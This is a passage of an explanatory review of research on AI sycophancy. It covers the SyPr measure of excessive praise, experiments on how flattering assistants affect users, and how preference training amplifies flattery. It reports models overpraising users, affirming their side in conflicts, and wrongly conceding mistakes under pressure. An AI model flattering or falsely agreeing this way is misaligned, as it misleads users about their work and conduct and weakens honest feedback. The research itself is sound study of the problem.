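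Advice on how to improve makes the clearest difference. In seven direct comparisons, criticism with advice left people more motivated than criticism alone (g = 0.95, confidence interval 0.33 to 1.58). In one of these studies, the experimenter told people they had done badly at a word search, regardless of how they had actually done, and added that players often forget to look for words running diagonally upwards. The equivalent for the new writer would be to say that a coincidence resolves the plot and suggest introducing its cause in the second scene.

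Four comparisons tested wise feedback, in which the critic explains that the comments reflect high expectations and is confident that the person can meet them, and says so. This also did better than plain criticism (g = 0.44), and it encourages people without requiring praise for their work. Evidence is weaker that it helps to measure people against a fixed standard instead of against each other, because that result appeared only when Fong and colleagues assumed that every study had the same true effect.

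Criticism given in person had practically no effect on motivation compared with neutral or no feedback (g = 0.01). Less reassuringly for AI assistants, criticism delivered in other ways, mostly through some kind of technology, lowered motivation (g = –0.49). Only eight samples received criticism in these other ways, and the method of delivery made no difference when criticism was compared with positive feedback. The feedback in all 78 studies was also made up and given in laboratories. Accurate criticism of work a user cares about might be more painful, or more useful.

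### How SyPr measures excessive praise

To find out whether AI models overpraise, researchers must decide how much praise a piece of work deserves. In *Sycophantic Praise* (June 2026), Daniel Vennemeyer and colleagues proposed a measure called SyPr, which compares the praise in a response with the praise the situation warrants.

A language model labels each sentence of the response as person praise, process praise, outcome praise or no praise, and rates the strength of any praise from 0 to 1. The observed praise, P, is the sum of these ratings for one kind of praise. The warranted praise, W, depends on the quality of the user's contribution, V, and the quality expected from that user, E. V and E both run from 0 to 1.

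$$W=\alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0+\beta_\Delta\,(V-E)\big),\qquad \text{excess}=\max(0,\;P-W)$$

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so warranted praise grows as people exceed expectations but never passes the ceiling α. Vennemeyer and colleagues estimated the three constants from human judgments and got α = 3.22, β₀ = –1.34 and β_Δ = 4.23 for all three kinds of praise. The final score is a weighted sum of the three excesses. A response with too little praise has an excess of zero.

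Suppose the new writer's story has a quality of 0.3, and the expected quality for a beginner is 0.4. The assistant calls the story remarkable (strength 0.8) and the ending strong (0.4), so the observed outcome praise is 1.2. V – E is –0.1, so the expression in brackets is –1.34 + 4.23 × (–0.1) = –1.76. The curve converts this to about 0.15, and multiplying by 3.22 gives a warranted praise of 0.47. The excess is 1.2 – 0.47 = 0.73. If the assistant also called the writer a natural, that would count separately as person praise.

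The same two compliments can be excessive or not, depending on the story and the writer. These qualities and strengths are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Story and writer | Quality V | Expected E | Warranted praise | Excess if P = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak story, beginner | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Good story, beginner | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.89 | 0 |
| Good story, professional | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

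The last two rows show a questionable feature of the measure. The stories are equally good, but the beginner deserves almost three times as much praise because the measure counts only the gap between quality and expectation. People often praise beginners and children this way, but a beginner who receives exactly the warranted amount could mistake "good for a first story" for "good enough to publish". The formula also reproduces the logic of the paradoxical effect. If a reviewer follows it and two people get the same result, the one praised more can conclude that the reviewer expected less of them.

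### How well the measure matches human judgment

Two of the researchers labelled the praise in 1,000 responses from two models as warranted or excessive. They used part of this set to fit SyPr and the rest to test it. SyPr reached an AUROC of 0.919, meaning it gave a randomly chosen excessive response a higher score than a randomly chosen warranted one about 92% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. GPT-5.4, asked to judge the full conversations, scored 0.700, and an earlier measure of sycophancy, based on signs such as validation and indirectness, scored 0.763.

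A simple total of the observed praise scored 0.851, so much of SyPr's success comes from simply detecting praise. Accounting for the work's quality raised the score only to 0.863. Most of the remaining gain came from accounting for the user's expected ability.

The researchers could have fitted SyPr to their own idea of too much praise, so they asked two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years of classroom experience, to label responses using only a definition of praise. Against the teachers' labels, the AUROC fell to 0.843, still well above the alternatives. The teachers agreed moderately with each other, at 0.58 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), and less with the researchers, at 0.45. People can recognise excessive praise, but they disagree about many cases, so small differences in SyPr rates mean little.

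### How much four models overpraise

Vennemeyer and colleagues ran 13,200 test cases on each of four models. Each case paired a user, such as a five-year-old, an engineer or a therapist, with a contribution of known quality. In half the cases, the user also asked "What do you think?"

| Model | Any praise | Excessive praise | Excessive, no question | Excessive, "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
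| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 68.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 74.1% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B (Alibaba) | 81.8% | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 88.2% | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The first column counts even a plain "That's correct" as weak praise, so it is less alarming than it looks. The rates of excessive praise are more worrying, especially when users ask for an opinion, as most people do when they share a story. The work was the same with and without the question, so asking for feedback made it less accurate. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the question as a request for reassurance.

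The table doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraises more. The two conditions were the same size, so each model's overall rate should be midway between its figures in the last two columns. This is true for three of the models but not for GPT-5.4, whose midpoint is about 11%, so at least one of its published figures is probably wrong. When the researchers labelled responses by hand, they found excessive praise in 17.0% of GPT-5.4's and 18.6% of Claude's, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap between these two models and the other two is much larger.

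The rate of excessive praise depended more on the subject of the conversation than on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9% of the moral-reasoning cases but only 0.3% of the chemistry cases. In moral reasoning, the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The contrast between subjects also appears in the human labels, although it is smaller for Claude (29.6% in moral reasoning and 5.7% in chemistry). For GPT-5.4, the human-labeled rates were 49.6% and 1.0%.

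A model can call a moral argument thoughtful without making a definite error, because there is no answer key as there is in chemistry. In one example, a therapist defended a decision by saying little more than that being there seems better than walking away. Claude described this as "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally." Fiction has no answer key either, so feedback on stories is probably closer to the moral-reasoning figures than to the chemistry ones, although the study included no creative writing.

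Because of these differences, the overall rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Slightly more than half of the cases involved moral reasoning or statements that sound profound but mean very little. A student who uses an assistant only for chemistry homework would see excessive praise much less often than the table suggests, and someone who mostly discusses personal decisions might see it more often.

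A marking scheme might supply the standard that open-ended work lacks. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, Agostini and Picasso (2026) gave seven models from 2024 a scheme for marking student projects and told them to be impartial. They concluded that models can write well-structured feedback when given clear instructions. But they assessed the feedback by whether it contained elements such as praise, criticism and advice, which doesn't show whether the students had earned the praise.

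### What the models praise, and how little it varies

All four models mostly gave outcome praise, so the research on person and process praise only partly applies to AI assistants. Calling a user a natural may be riskier, but an assistant is more likely to exaggerate how good the user's story is. Psychologists have studied the effects of outcome praise less than those of person and process praise.

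Vennemeyer and colleagues also sorted the praise by the quality it credited to the user or the work. Praise for insight, such as "nuanced" or "profound", was the most common, appearing in 19.5% to 44.0% of responses, depending on the model. Nearly all of it was excessive, with excessive praise for insight appearing in 17.2% to 43.0% of responses. Praise for an achievement, such as solving a problem, appeared in 13.0% to 22.9% of responses and was excessive in only 4.2% to 5.0%. An assistant's praise for an achievement is therefore more trustworthy than its praise for insight.

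The models hardly adjusted their praise to what the user deserved. The researchers divided the cases into ten groups by warranted praise, apparently adding the three kinds together. From the lowest group to the highest, average warranted praise rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 to 8.12. GPT-5.4's average observed praise rose only about fourfold, from 0.43 to 1.87. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rose from 1.29 to 3.06, and it praised the least deserving users more than Claude or GPT-5.4 praised most other users.

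The figure of 200 deserves some scepticism because the human judges decided only whether praise was excessive, not how much would have been right. We can't tell from their labels whether an excellent answer deserves 3 points of praise or 8. The fourfold rise in observed praise doesn't depend on how much an excellent answer deserves. It shows that users can learn something from how strongly a model praises them, but not much from whether it praises them at all.

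The models' praise also depended little on who the user was. In the maths, chemistry and economics cases, Claude praised 67.7% of the least able users and about 51% of the most able, while GPT-5.4 praised between 55.4% and 60.0% at every level of ability. In moral reasoning and the profound-sounding statements, the models often praised even experts. This may give users less reason to feel insulted, because praise given to experts and beginners alike is little evidence of what an assistant expects of either.

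SyPr has other limits. It rates single, short responses, while a user may hear hundreds of compliments over several months. The percentages describe particular models from 2025 and early 2026, and companies have since released newer ones. Training for user approval, which probably causes much of the overpraise, also changes between versions.

SyPr measures what models write, not how it affects users. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test whether users believed the praise, enjoyed their work more or judged their own ability less accurately. Only experiments with users can show that. A low score is therefore evidence that a model's praise is proportionate, but not that it is good for the user.

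## What AI encouragement does to the people who receive it

Researchers were testing how compliments from a computer affect people long before chatbots became common. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. People in the flattery group knew the compliments didn't depend on how well they did, but they still felt better, rated their own performance higher and thought more of the computer than people who got generic feedback. They reacted much like the people who believed the praise was sincere.

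Groups of about 14 people are too small to show that flattery works as well as sincere praise. But the result suggests that knowing an assistant praises everyone doesn't fully protect users.

These were people's own reports of how they felt and how well they had done. Newer experiments have looked at how hard people work, how they judge their own conduct and whom they turn to for advice, all of which could respond differently.

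### Praise and agreement

Most experiments with modern AI systems don't test praise on its own. Researchers usually instruct a language model to agree with users and affirm their views, then compare it with a model that stays neutral or pushes back. A model instructed to agree often praises users too, in which case the experiment can't show whether agreement or praise had the effect.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) varied compliments and agreement separately in an experiment with 224 people. They talked to an assistant that was either complimentary or neutral in manner, and that either moved towards the user's position or kept its own. Moving towards the user's position made the assistant seem more authentic and trustworthy when its manner was neutral, but less so when it was complimentary.

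When an assistant compliments users and also changes its position to agree with them, they may suspect that it is trying to please them. A neutral manner gives them less reason for suspicion. If so, a company that removed its assistant's compliments but not its tendency to agree might make that agreement more persuasive. The experiment measured trust, so it doesn't show whether compliments make people work harder or enjoy a task more.

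### Effort after flattering and frank feedback

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) is the study closest to the case of the writer and the story. Naveed and Fain asked 198 people to write two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from an AI and then revised the email themselves. The AI had instructions not to write or rewrite anything.

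Each participant got feedback from one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. The mildly sycophantic version offered support first and criticized very gently, and the strongly sycophantic version put agreement and validation before accuracy. The default version had no such instructions.

| Version of the AI | Words added in revision | Gain in quality (0–5 scale) |
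|---|---|---|
| Objective | 14.65 | 0.34 |
| Default | 8.88 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 6.69 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.78 | 0.24 |

People who got objective feedback added about eight more words than people who got mildly sycophantic feedback (confidence interval 2.8 to 13.7). That is the only reliable difference in the table. Effort didn't fall steadily as flattery increased, since people who got strongly sycophantic feedback added slightly more words than those who got the mild version.

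The number of words added is a rough measure of effort. A frank reviewer may point out a missing order number, which takes only a few words to add, and cutting a rambling paragraph is hard work that lowers the count. Naveed and Fain also measured how much of the text people changed in total, and the four versions did not differ reliably on that measure. The final emails did not differ in quality either, according to another AI model that graded them without being told which feedback the writer had received. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the emails may have been too easy to leave much room for improvement. The experiment offers weak evidence that flattery makes people revise less, and no evidence that it makes their writing worse.

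Some other trials of AI feedback had more positive results. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, summarise an experiment by Meyer and colleagues with 459 tenth-grade students who were learning English. Some students revised an essay using feedback from GPT-3.5, while the others received only a general instruction to revise. Students who got the feedback reported more motivation for future writing tasks (d = 0.36) and more positive emotions (d = 0.34). Their revisions were slightly better (d = 0.19), but their next essay, on a new topic, was not reliably better than the other group's.

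This is good news about feedback but weak evidence about encouragement. The comparison group got no comments, so the other students may have felt more motivated because the AI told them what to fix. That explanation fits the finding by Fong and colleagues that advice makes criticism much less discouraging. To measure the effect of praise, researchers would have to give two groups the same advice and add praise for only one.

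### Encouragement from an AI and encouragement from a person

The same words may have a different effect when people think a person wrote them. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026), 148 people worked through a four-part tutorial on making pictures with code. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback, which mixed encouragement with corrections. Two groups knew that the feedback came from an AI, while a third group of 50 was told that it came from a human teaching assistant.

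Those who believed in the teaching assistant spent about 28% longer on each part than people who had waited just as long for feedback from the AI (d = 0.61). This result missed the strict threshold that Morris and Maes set in advance to allow for testing five outcomes. The story did not convince 23 of the 50 people. These 23 wrote simpler programs than people who knew they were dealing with an AI (d = 0.77), and reported less interest in the task than any other group.

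Morris and Maes assigned only the label at random, not whether participants believed it, so their results don't establish that human attention motivates people or that a false claim of it backfires. They asked participants afterward what they believed, and people who had enjoyed the tutorial may have been readier to think that someone had taken an interest in their work. By Morris and Maes's account, the doubters pulled the average for the whole group down to roughly the level of the AI groups or below it, so telling people that the encouragement came from a human produced no clear benefit overall.

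A fully randomised comparison in the same experiment provides stronger evidence. People who waited a minute for the AI's feedback wrote more complex programs than people who got it after five seconds (d = 0.55), perhaps because the pause gave them time to think. Most assistants answer at once, so their encouragement may arrive before users have formed their own opinion.

### Six months with an AI companion

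*When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues, 2026) followed people for much longer. The study gave 280 students in Lausanne, Switzerland, a goal of 10,000 steps a day. Some students pursued it alone, some had another student as a partner, and the rest had an AI companion called Alex, drawn as either a human or a cyborg. Alex ran on GPT-4o, messaged anyone who had been silent for a day and reported made-up step counts of its own. After three months the researchers switched off all the social features, but the app kept counting steps for another three months.

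Students in the two groups with an AI companion rated their bond with it between 4.0 and 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Students with a human partner rated that bond at about 2.6, partly because many pairs hardly talked. Yet neither group with an AI companion walked reliably more than the students who were on their own. One participant told interviewers that "despite all the kind words I didn't get more motivated".

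The detailed results are somewhat worse than that. Relative to their own starting levels, both AI groups did less well than the students walking alone, both while Alex was active and in the three months afterwards. This may not be an undermining effect, because the gap opened while the encouragement was still going on, and undermining usually appears after a reward stops. The study's statistical model also seems to allow for differences in how much people walk but not in how their walking changes over time, which would make such gaps look more certain than they are. Only 128 students supplied step data for the full six months.

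The safest conclusion is that people can bond with a friendly AI even if it doesn't lead them to do more. A company that judged Alex by how much users liked it would have considered it a success.

The three months after the companions disappeared are the closest these experiments come to a free-choice measure, since they show what people did once the encouragement had stopped. But students walk to lectures whether or not they enjoy walking, and Alex combined encouragement with reminders and comparison. None of the experiments described here paired praise from an AI with a standard free-choice measure, so they can't show whether such praise strengthens or weakens intrinsic motivation. The older experiments with human praise are still the better guide to that question.

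Some students also complained that Alex insisted on a walk when they had no time for one, or sent reminders during exams. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested similar pressure with 158 people, who imagined telling a chatbot about a plan such as ordering a large pizza. One chatbot replied with sentences like "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese." Another respected the user's choice and asked whether they had considered something lighter.

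The blunt version made people angrier, left them feeling less free to choose and made them less inclined to follow the advice. They found the polite version more persuasive but rather boring. The chatbots corrected people rather than praising them, so the experiment doesn't test controlling praise. But it shows that people can feel pressured by a "should" even when they know it came from software, which makes it more plausible that Ryan's findings about controlling praise also apply to AI assistants.

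### Giving up after the AI has supplied the answers

Using an AI may also lead people to give up sooner for a reason unrelated to praise. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people practised fractions or reading comprehension, some with an assistant based on GPT-5. In the fraction experiments, the assistant had been given every solution in advance, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they solved.

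| Experiment | Solved after losing the AI | Solved without ever having it | Skipped after losing the AI | Skipped without ever having it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The drop in unaided performance was reliable in all three experiments, but the evidence on persistence is less consistent. In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants from the comparison group but not from the AI group, where the assistant could solve the problems for them. Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before practice began, and the difference in skipping was no longer reliable (d = 0.10). It was reliable again in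 the reading experiment (d = 0.42).

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mostly used it to get answers, and they later skipped 13% of the problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification skipped 5%, and the comparison group skipped 7%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less patient to begin with, although the groups had performed about equally on the test before the practice.

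Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why ready answers might make people give up. After seeing problems solved in seconds, people may feel that ordinary work takes too long. They also miss the chance to find out what they can do without help. Neither explanation involves praise, and an assistant can give answers without praise or praise without answers. If a writer abandons a second story after the assistant rewrote the weak ending of the first and called them a natural, these experiments would be a reason to suspect the rewriting before the praise.

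AI help doesn't have to reduce persistence. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues with 257 students on a beginners' programming course. Half received feedback from GPT-4 on error messages during the first part of each module. While it was available, they took fewer breaks and spent less time repeating unsuccessful attempts. After the researchers withdrew it, the two groups no longer differed reliably, and there was no sign that the students who had received the feedback gave up more easily than before.

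Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, found that people worked longer and did better work for a computer that had helped them earlier than for a different computer. They attributed this to people feeling they should return a favour. An assistant that has just been useful may therefore have some influence over its user even before it compliments them.

### Whether users come to overrate themselves

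In Fogg and Nass's study, participants who were flattered rated their own performance higher than the other participants rated theirs. Recent experiments have mostly tested whether a sycophantic AI raises people's opinion of themselves in general.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues with 3,285 participants in total. Some participants discussed a divisive political issue, such as gun control, with either a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views or one that challenged them. Others talked to a chatbot without special instructions or chatted about cats and dogs. Talking to the sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them. It also made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on several desirable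 traits.

The third experiment tested two parts of chatbot sycophancy separately. Some chatbots supplied facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed with the participant. People's views became more extreme and more certain mainly because of the one-sided facts, while their enjoyment of the conversation came mainly from the validation. Warm approval by itself may therefore do more to make people like an AI than to change what they believe. That would make kind words less worrying, but it would also make people's enjoyment a poor sign of how much an AI has misled them.

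In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the same rise in self-regard over a longer period and did not find it. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 conversations over three weeks. At the end, the sycophantic and neutral groups rated themselves about equally favourably against the average person (d = 0.06, p = .26), and an effect above about 0.17 is unlikely. The evidence that the sycophantic group rated themselves more favourably against people they knew was slightly stronger, but still inconclusive (d = 0.11, p = .08).

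The two results can both be right. Rathje and colleagues questioned people right after a political conversation, when a boost could still be fresh, while Ibrahim and colleagues waited until the end of the three weeks. The comparisons may matter too, because if a chatbot that argues with people lowers their opinion of themselves, a flattering chatbot will seem to raise it more when compared with that chatbot than with a neutral one. There is moderate evidence for a short-lived boost but, so far, little for a lasting one.

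Neither team asked people to judge something they had made. Someone could keep a realistic view of their intelligence and honesty while badly overrating a short story they wrote. Overrating the story matters more for a user who wants to know whether a draft is ready to send out, and there is less evidence from modern AI about this mistake than about general self-regard.

### How affirmation changes people's view of a conflict

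The clearest effects of sycophantic AI concern how people judge their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the readers. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model.

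Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The figures below are the differences between the sycophantic group and the other group on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | +2.07 | –1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | +1.55 | –1.04 |
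| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | –0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people talked about their own lives, probably because they already had firm opinions about what happened. Even so, a one-point shift on a seven-point scale is large for one conversation. Willingness to make amends dropped by about half a point, and nobody checked whether people later apologised.

Two of the experiments help separate the effects of agreement and tone. A warm, informal reply changed people's judgments no more than a machine-like one with the same message, and labelling the reply as human or AI made no reliable difference. Telling people they had been right did affect their judgments, especially if they thought the adviser was objective. Warmth is not quite the same as praise, since a reply can be friendly without complimenting the user, but the result suggests that a cooler tone would do little good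 if the assistant still took the user's side.

The main weakness is that, in the imagined conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply told people they had been in the wrong. Some of the difference may therefore come from frank replies making people more self-critical rather than from sycophantic replies making them more self-righteous. The early experiments on person and process praise had the same problem because they had no neutral group.

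In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so this doesn't overturn their result, but it makes it more likely that part of their effect comes from the absence of criticism. Someone who asks an assistant instead of a frank friend misses that criticism either way, so the practical result for them is much the same.

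Conflicts with other people are also a special case, because an assistant that wrongly takes the user's side can harm someone outside the conversation. Telling a new writer that a weak story is remarkable does no comparable harm to anyone else, and these experiments are not evidence that such praise changes how the writer treats other people.

### Which kind of AI people prefer

People tend to like AI that affirms them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same research that covers two of the three experiments, reports that participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so none of them could compare the two.

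Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly about a personal problem with three AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, without knowing which was which. Participants then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

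The preference is clear but not overwhelming, since 45% of people chose an AI that did not take their side. They chose after only three exchanges with each AI, which favours the one that is pleasant right away. A writer who prefers a flattering reviewer after one page might well prefer a frank one after a year of rejections.

People don't always rate a more flattering AI more highly. Before their writing experiment, Naveed and Fain had 200 other people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with the same four versions of the AI. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful than the strongly sycophantic one (3.66 against 4.47 out of 5) and less satisfying than any of the others. But they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the default, and did not talk to them for longer.

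The default model was already fairly sycophantic. In separate tests it agreed with a user's stated opinion between 72% and 80% of the time, while a model that ignored the opinion would agree about half the time. So people may dislike an AI that holds back its approval, but not want more approval than assistants already give. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it, because their instructions changed both. If participants disliked the way it was expressed, an assistant that worded its disagreement better could be frank and still be popular.

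### Advice, friends and family

Liking an AI is harmless in itself, but it could change whom people turn to. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. People cared much more about getting emotional support and recognition of their strengths from someone close to them than from an AI. In a second study, 391 people talked to either a sycophantic AI or a neutral one. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI felt more than the others did that it had recognised their strengths (d = 0.73), which people in the first study cared more about getting from someone close to them. They did not feel that it had given them better information.

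In a third study, with 592 people, participants expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them after talking to the sycophantic AI (d = 0.18). They were also more inclined to feel that they had talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The study measured only their expectations, which a conversation with a real friend might have proved wrong.

In the three-week trial, where such conversations became a habit, people in the sycophantic group still preferred to seek advice from those close to them, but by a smaller margin than the neutral group (a difference of 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, d = 0.19). They were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70, d = 0.20). The researchers had preregistered the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so that result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

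The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to people comparing the AI with the humans around them. Participants in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. A statistical analysis linked this narrower gap to the lower satisfaction, but the researchers did not assign people to feel more or less understood, so the lower satisfaction could have caused the narrower gap. Someone who is unhappy with their friends for other reasons may find an AI understanding by contrast.

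These effects are small, but the exposure was also fairly mild. Participants had four conversations a week, and the AI, unlike many commercial assistants, didn't remember earlier ones. But the researchers chose topics where the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. These topics give an assistant more opportunity to be sycophantic than a request to check a paragraph does.

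Most of these results are weaker than the word "dependence" suggests. People in the sycophantic group did not spend less time with others. Their mood did not improve more than the neutral group's, though one might expect it to if they were coming to rely on the AI to feel good. The effects also were not concentrated among people with few social ties or high trust in AI.

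## How training for user approval produces flattery and pressure to stay

People tend to prefer an AI that affirms them, and companies train their assistants partly on what people prefer. In theory, even a slight preference for flattery among the people who judge replies can give the assistant a strong tendency to flatter. Researchers disagree about how much of the flattery in real assistants comes from this training, because some of it appears at earlier stages.

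### From comparisons to a tuned model

A company usually trains an assistant in at least three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies to users' requests. Preference training then pushes it towards replies that people rate highly.

In the classic form of preference training, people read two replies to the same request and choose the better one. The company uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any reply. The company then tunes the assistant to produce higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from how the assistant replied before.

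A widely used formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the scores to the choices. If two replies have scores r_A and r_B, the probability P that a person prefers A depends only on the difference between them:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Suppose two replies to the new writer give equally good advice, but one also calls the story remarkable. If raters choose the flattering reply 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

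Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a company tunes a model towards such scores. If π₀(y) is the probability of a reply y before tuning and β is the strength of the penalty, an ideally tuned model gives that reply with probability

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, the bonus of 0.41 multiplies the odds of flattery by about 58. A model that flattered in 10% of its replies before tuning (odds of 1 to 9) flatters in about 86% afterward (odds of about 6.4 to 1).

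The next table shows how this result depends on the raters and the penalty. In every case, the model flatters in 10% of its replies before tuning.

| Raters choosing the flattering reply | Bonus | Flattery after tuning, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 11% | 12% | 20% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 12% | 14% | 45% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 14% | 20% | 86% |

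In the last row, four in ten raters preferred the plain reply, but a weakly restrained model hardly ever gives it. Tuning rewards the model for whichever reply scores higher, so the model doesn't reproduce the split among raters.

These figures assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits them perfectly and tuning that reaches the exact optimum. They also assume that every flattering reply gets the same bonus and that the replies are otherwise equal. In practice, a plain reply may contain better advice, which will offset some or all of the bonus if raters notice it. The example shows how a small preference can grow, but it can't predict how much a real assistant will flatter.

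Strong tuning can even increase flattery that raters usually dislike. Suppose raters prefer the plain reply to nine out of ten flattering replies, by 60% to 40%, but the tenth is deft enough to beat the plain reply 70% of the time. With a penalty of 1, the share of flattering replies falls from 10% to about 8%. With stronger tuning, at a penalty of 0.1, it rises to about 98%, and nearly all of those replies are deft. This assumes that all plain replies score the same, since an outstanding plain reply would gain too. Shapira and colleagues show more generally that a few replies with very high scores can reverse the effect of tuning.

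The researchers also tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake higher than a correction. For each factual question in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, false agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

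So the reward models favoured the correction on most questions, and training a model on them would often make it more honest. But raters could check the answers to these questions. Accuracy may do less to offset a preference for flattery in fiction, which has no right answers to check.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the request also judges the replies, because that person may believe the mistake it contains. They did not test this. If they are right, writers who rate feedback on their own stories provide worse training data than strangers would.

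### Early evidence from human ratings

The first detailed evidence came from a team at Anthropic, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The team tested five assistants: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. It asked them to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems, then repeated the request with an added line such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". The assistants commented more favourably on the same text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and less favourably when the user claimed to dislike it.

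The assistants also gave way under mild pressure. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least.

To find out whether human ratings encourage this, the team analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled the replies on 23 features, such as whether they were truthful, empathetic or in line with the user's beliefs. No single feature changed the chance that people preferred a reply by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though not always the best.

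In the worked example, even a small preference for flattering replies, 56% to 44%, would raise flattery from 10% to 55% at a penalty of 0.1. However, when Sharma and colleagues optimised replies for the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. People also preferred truthful replies, and real training rewards many qualities at once, some of which count against flattery.

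This is good evidence that ratings reward agreement to some extent, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused the assistants' behaviour, because the study did not compare each assistant with a version without preference training. The analysis of ratings also covered agreement with users' beliefs, not praise for their work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

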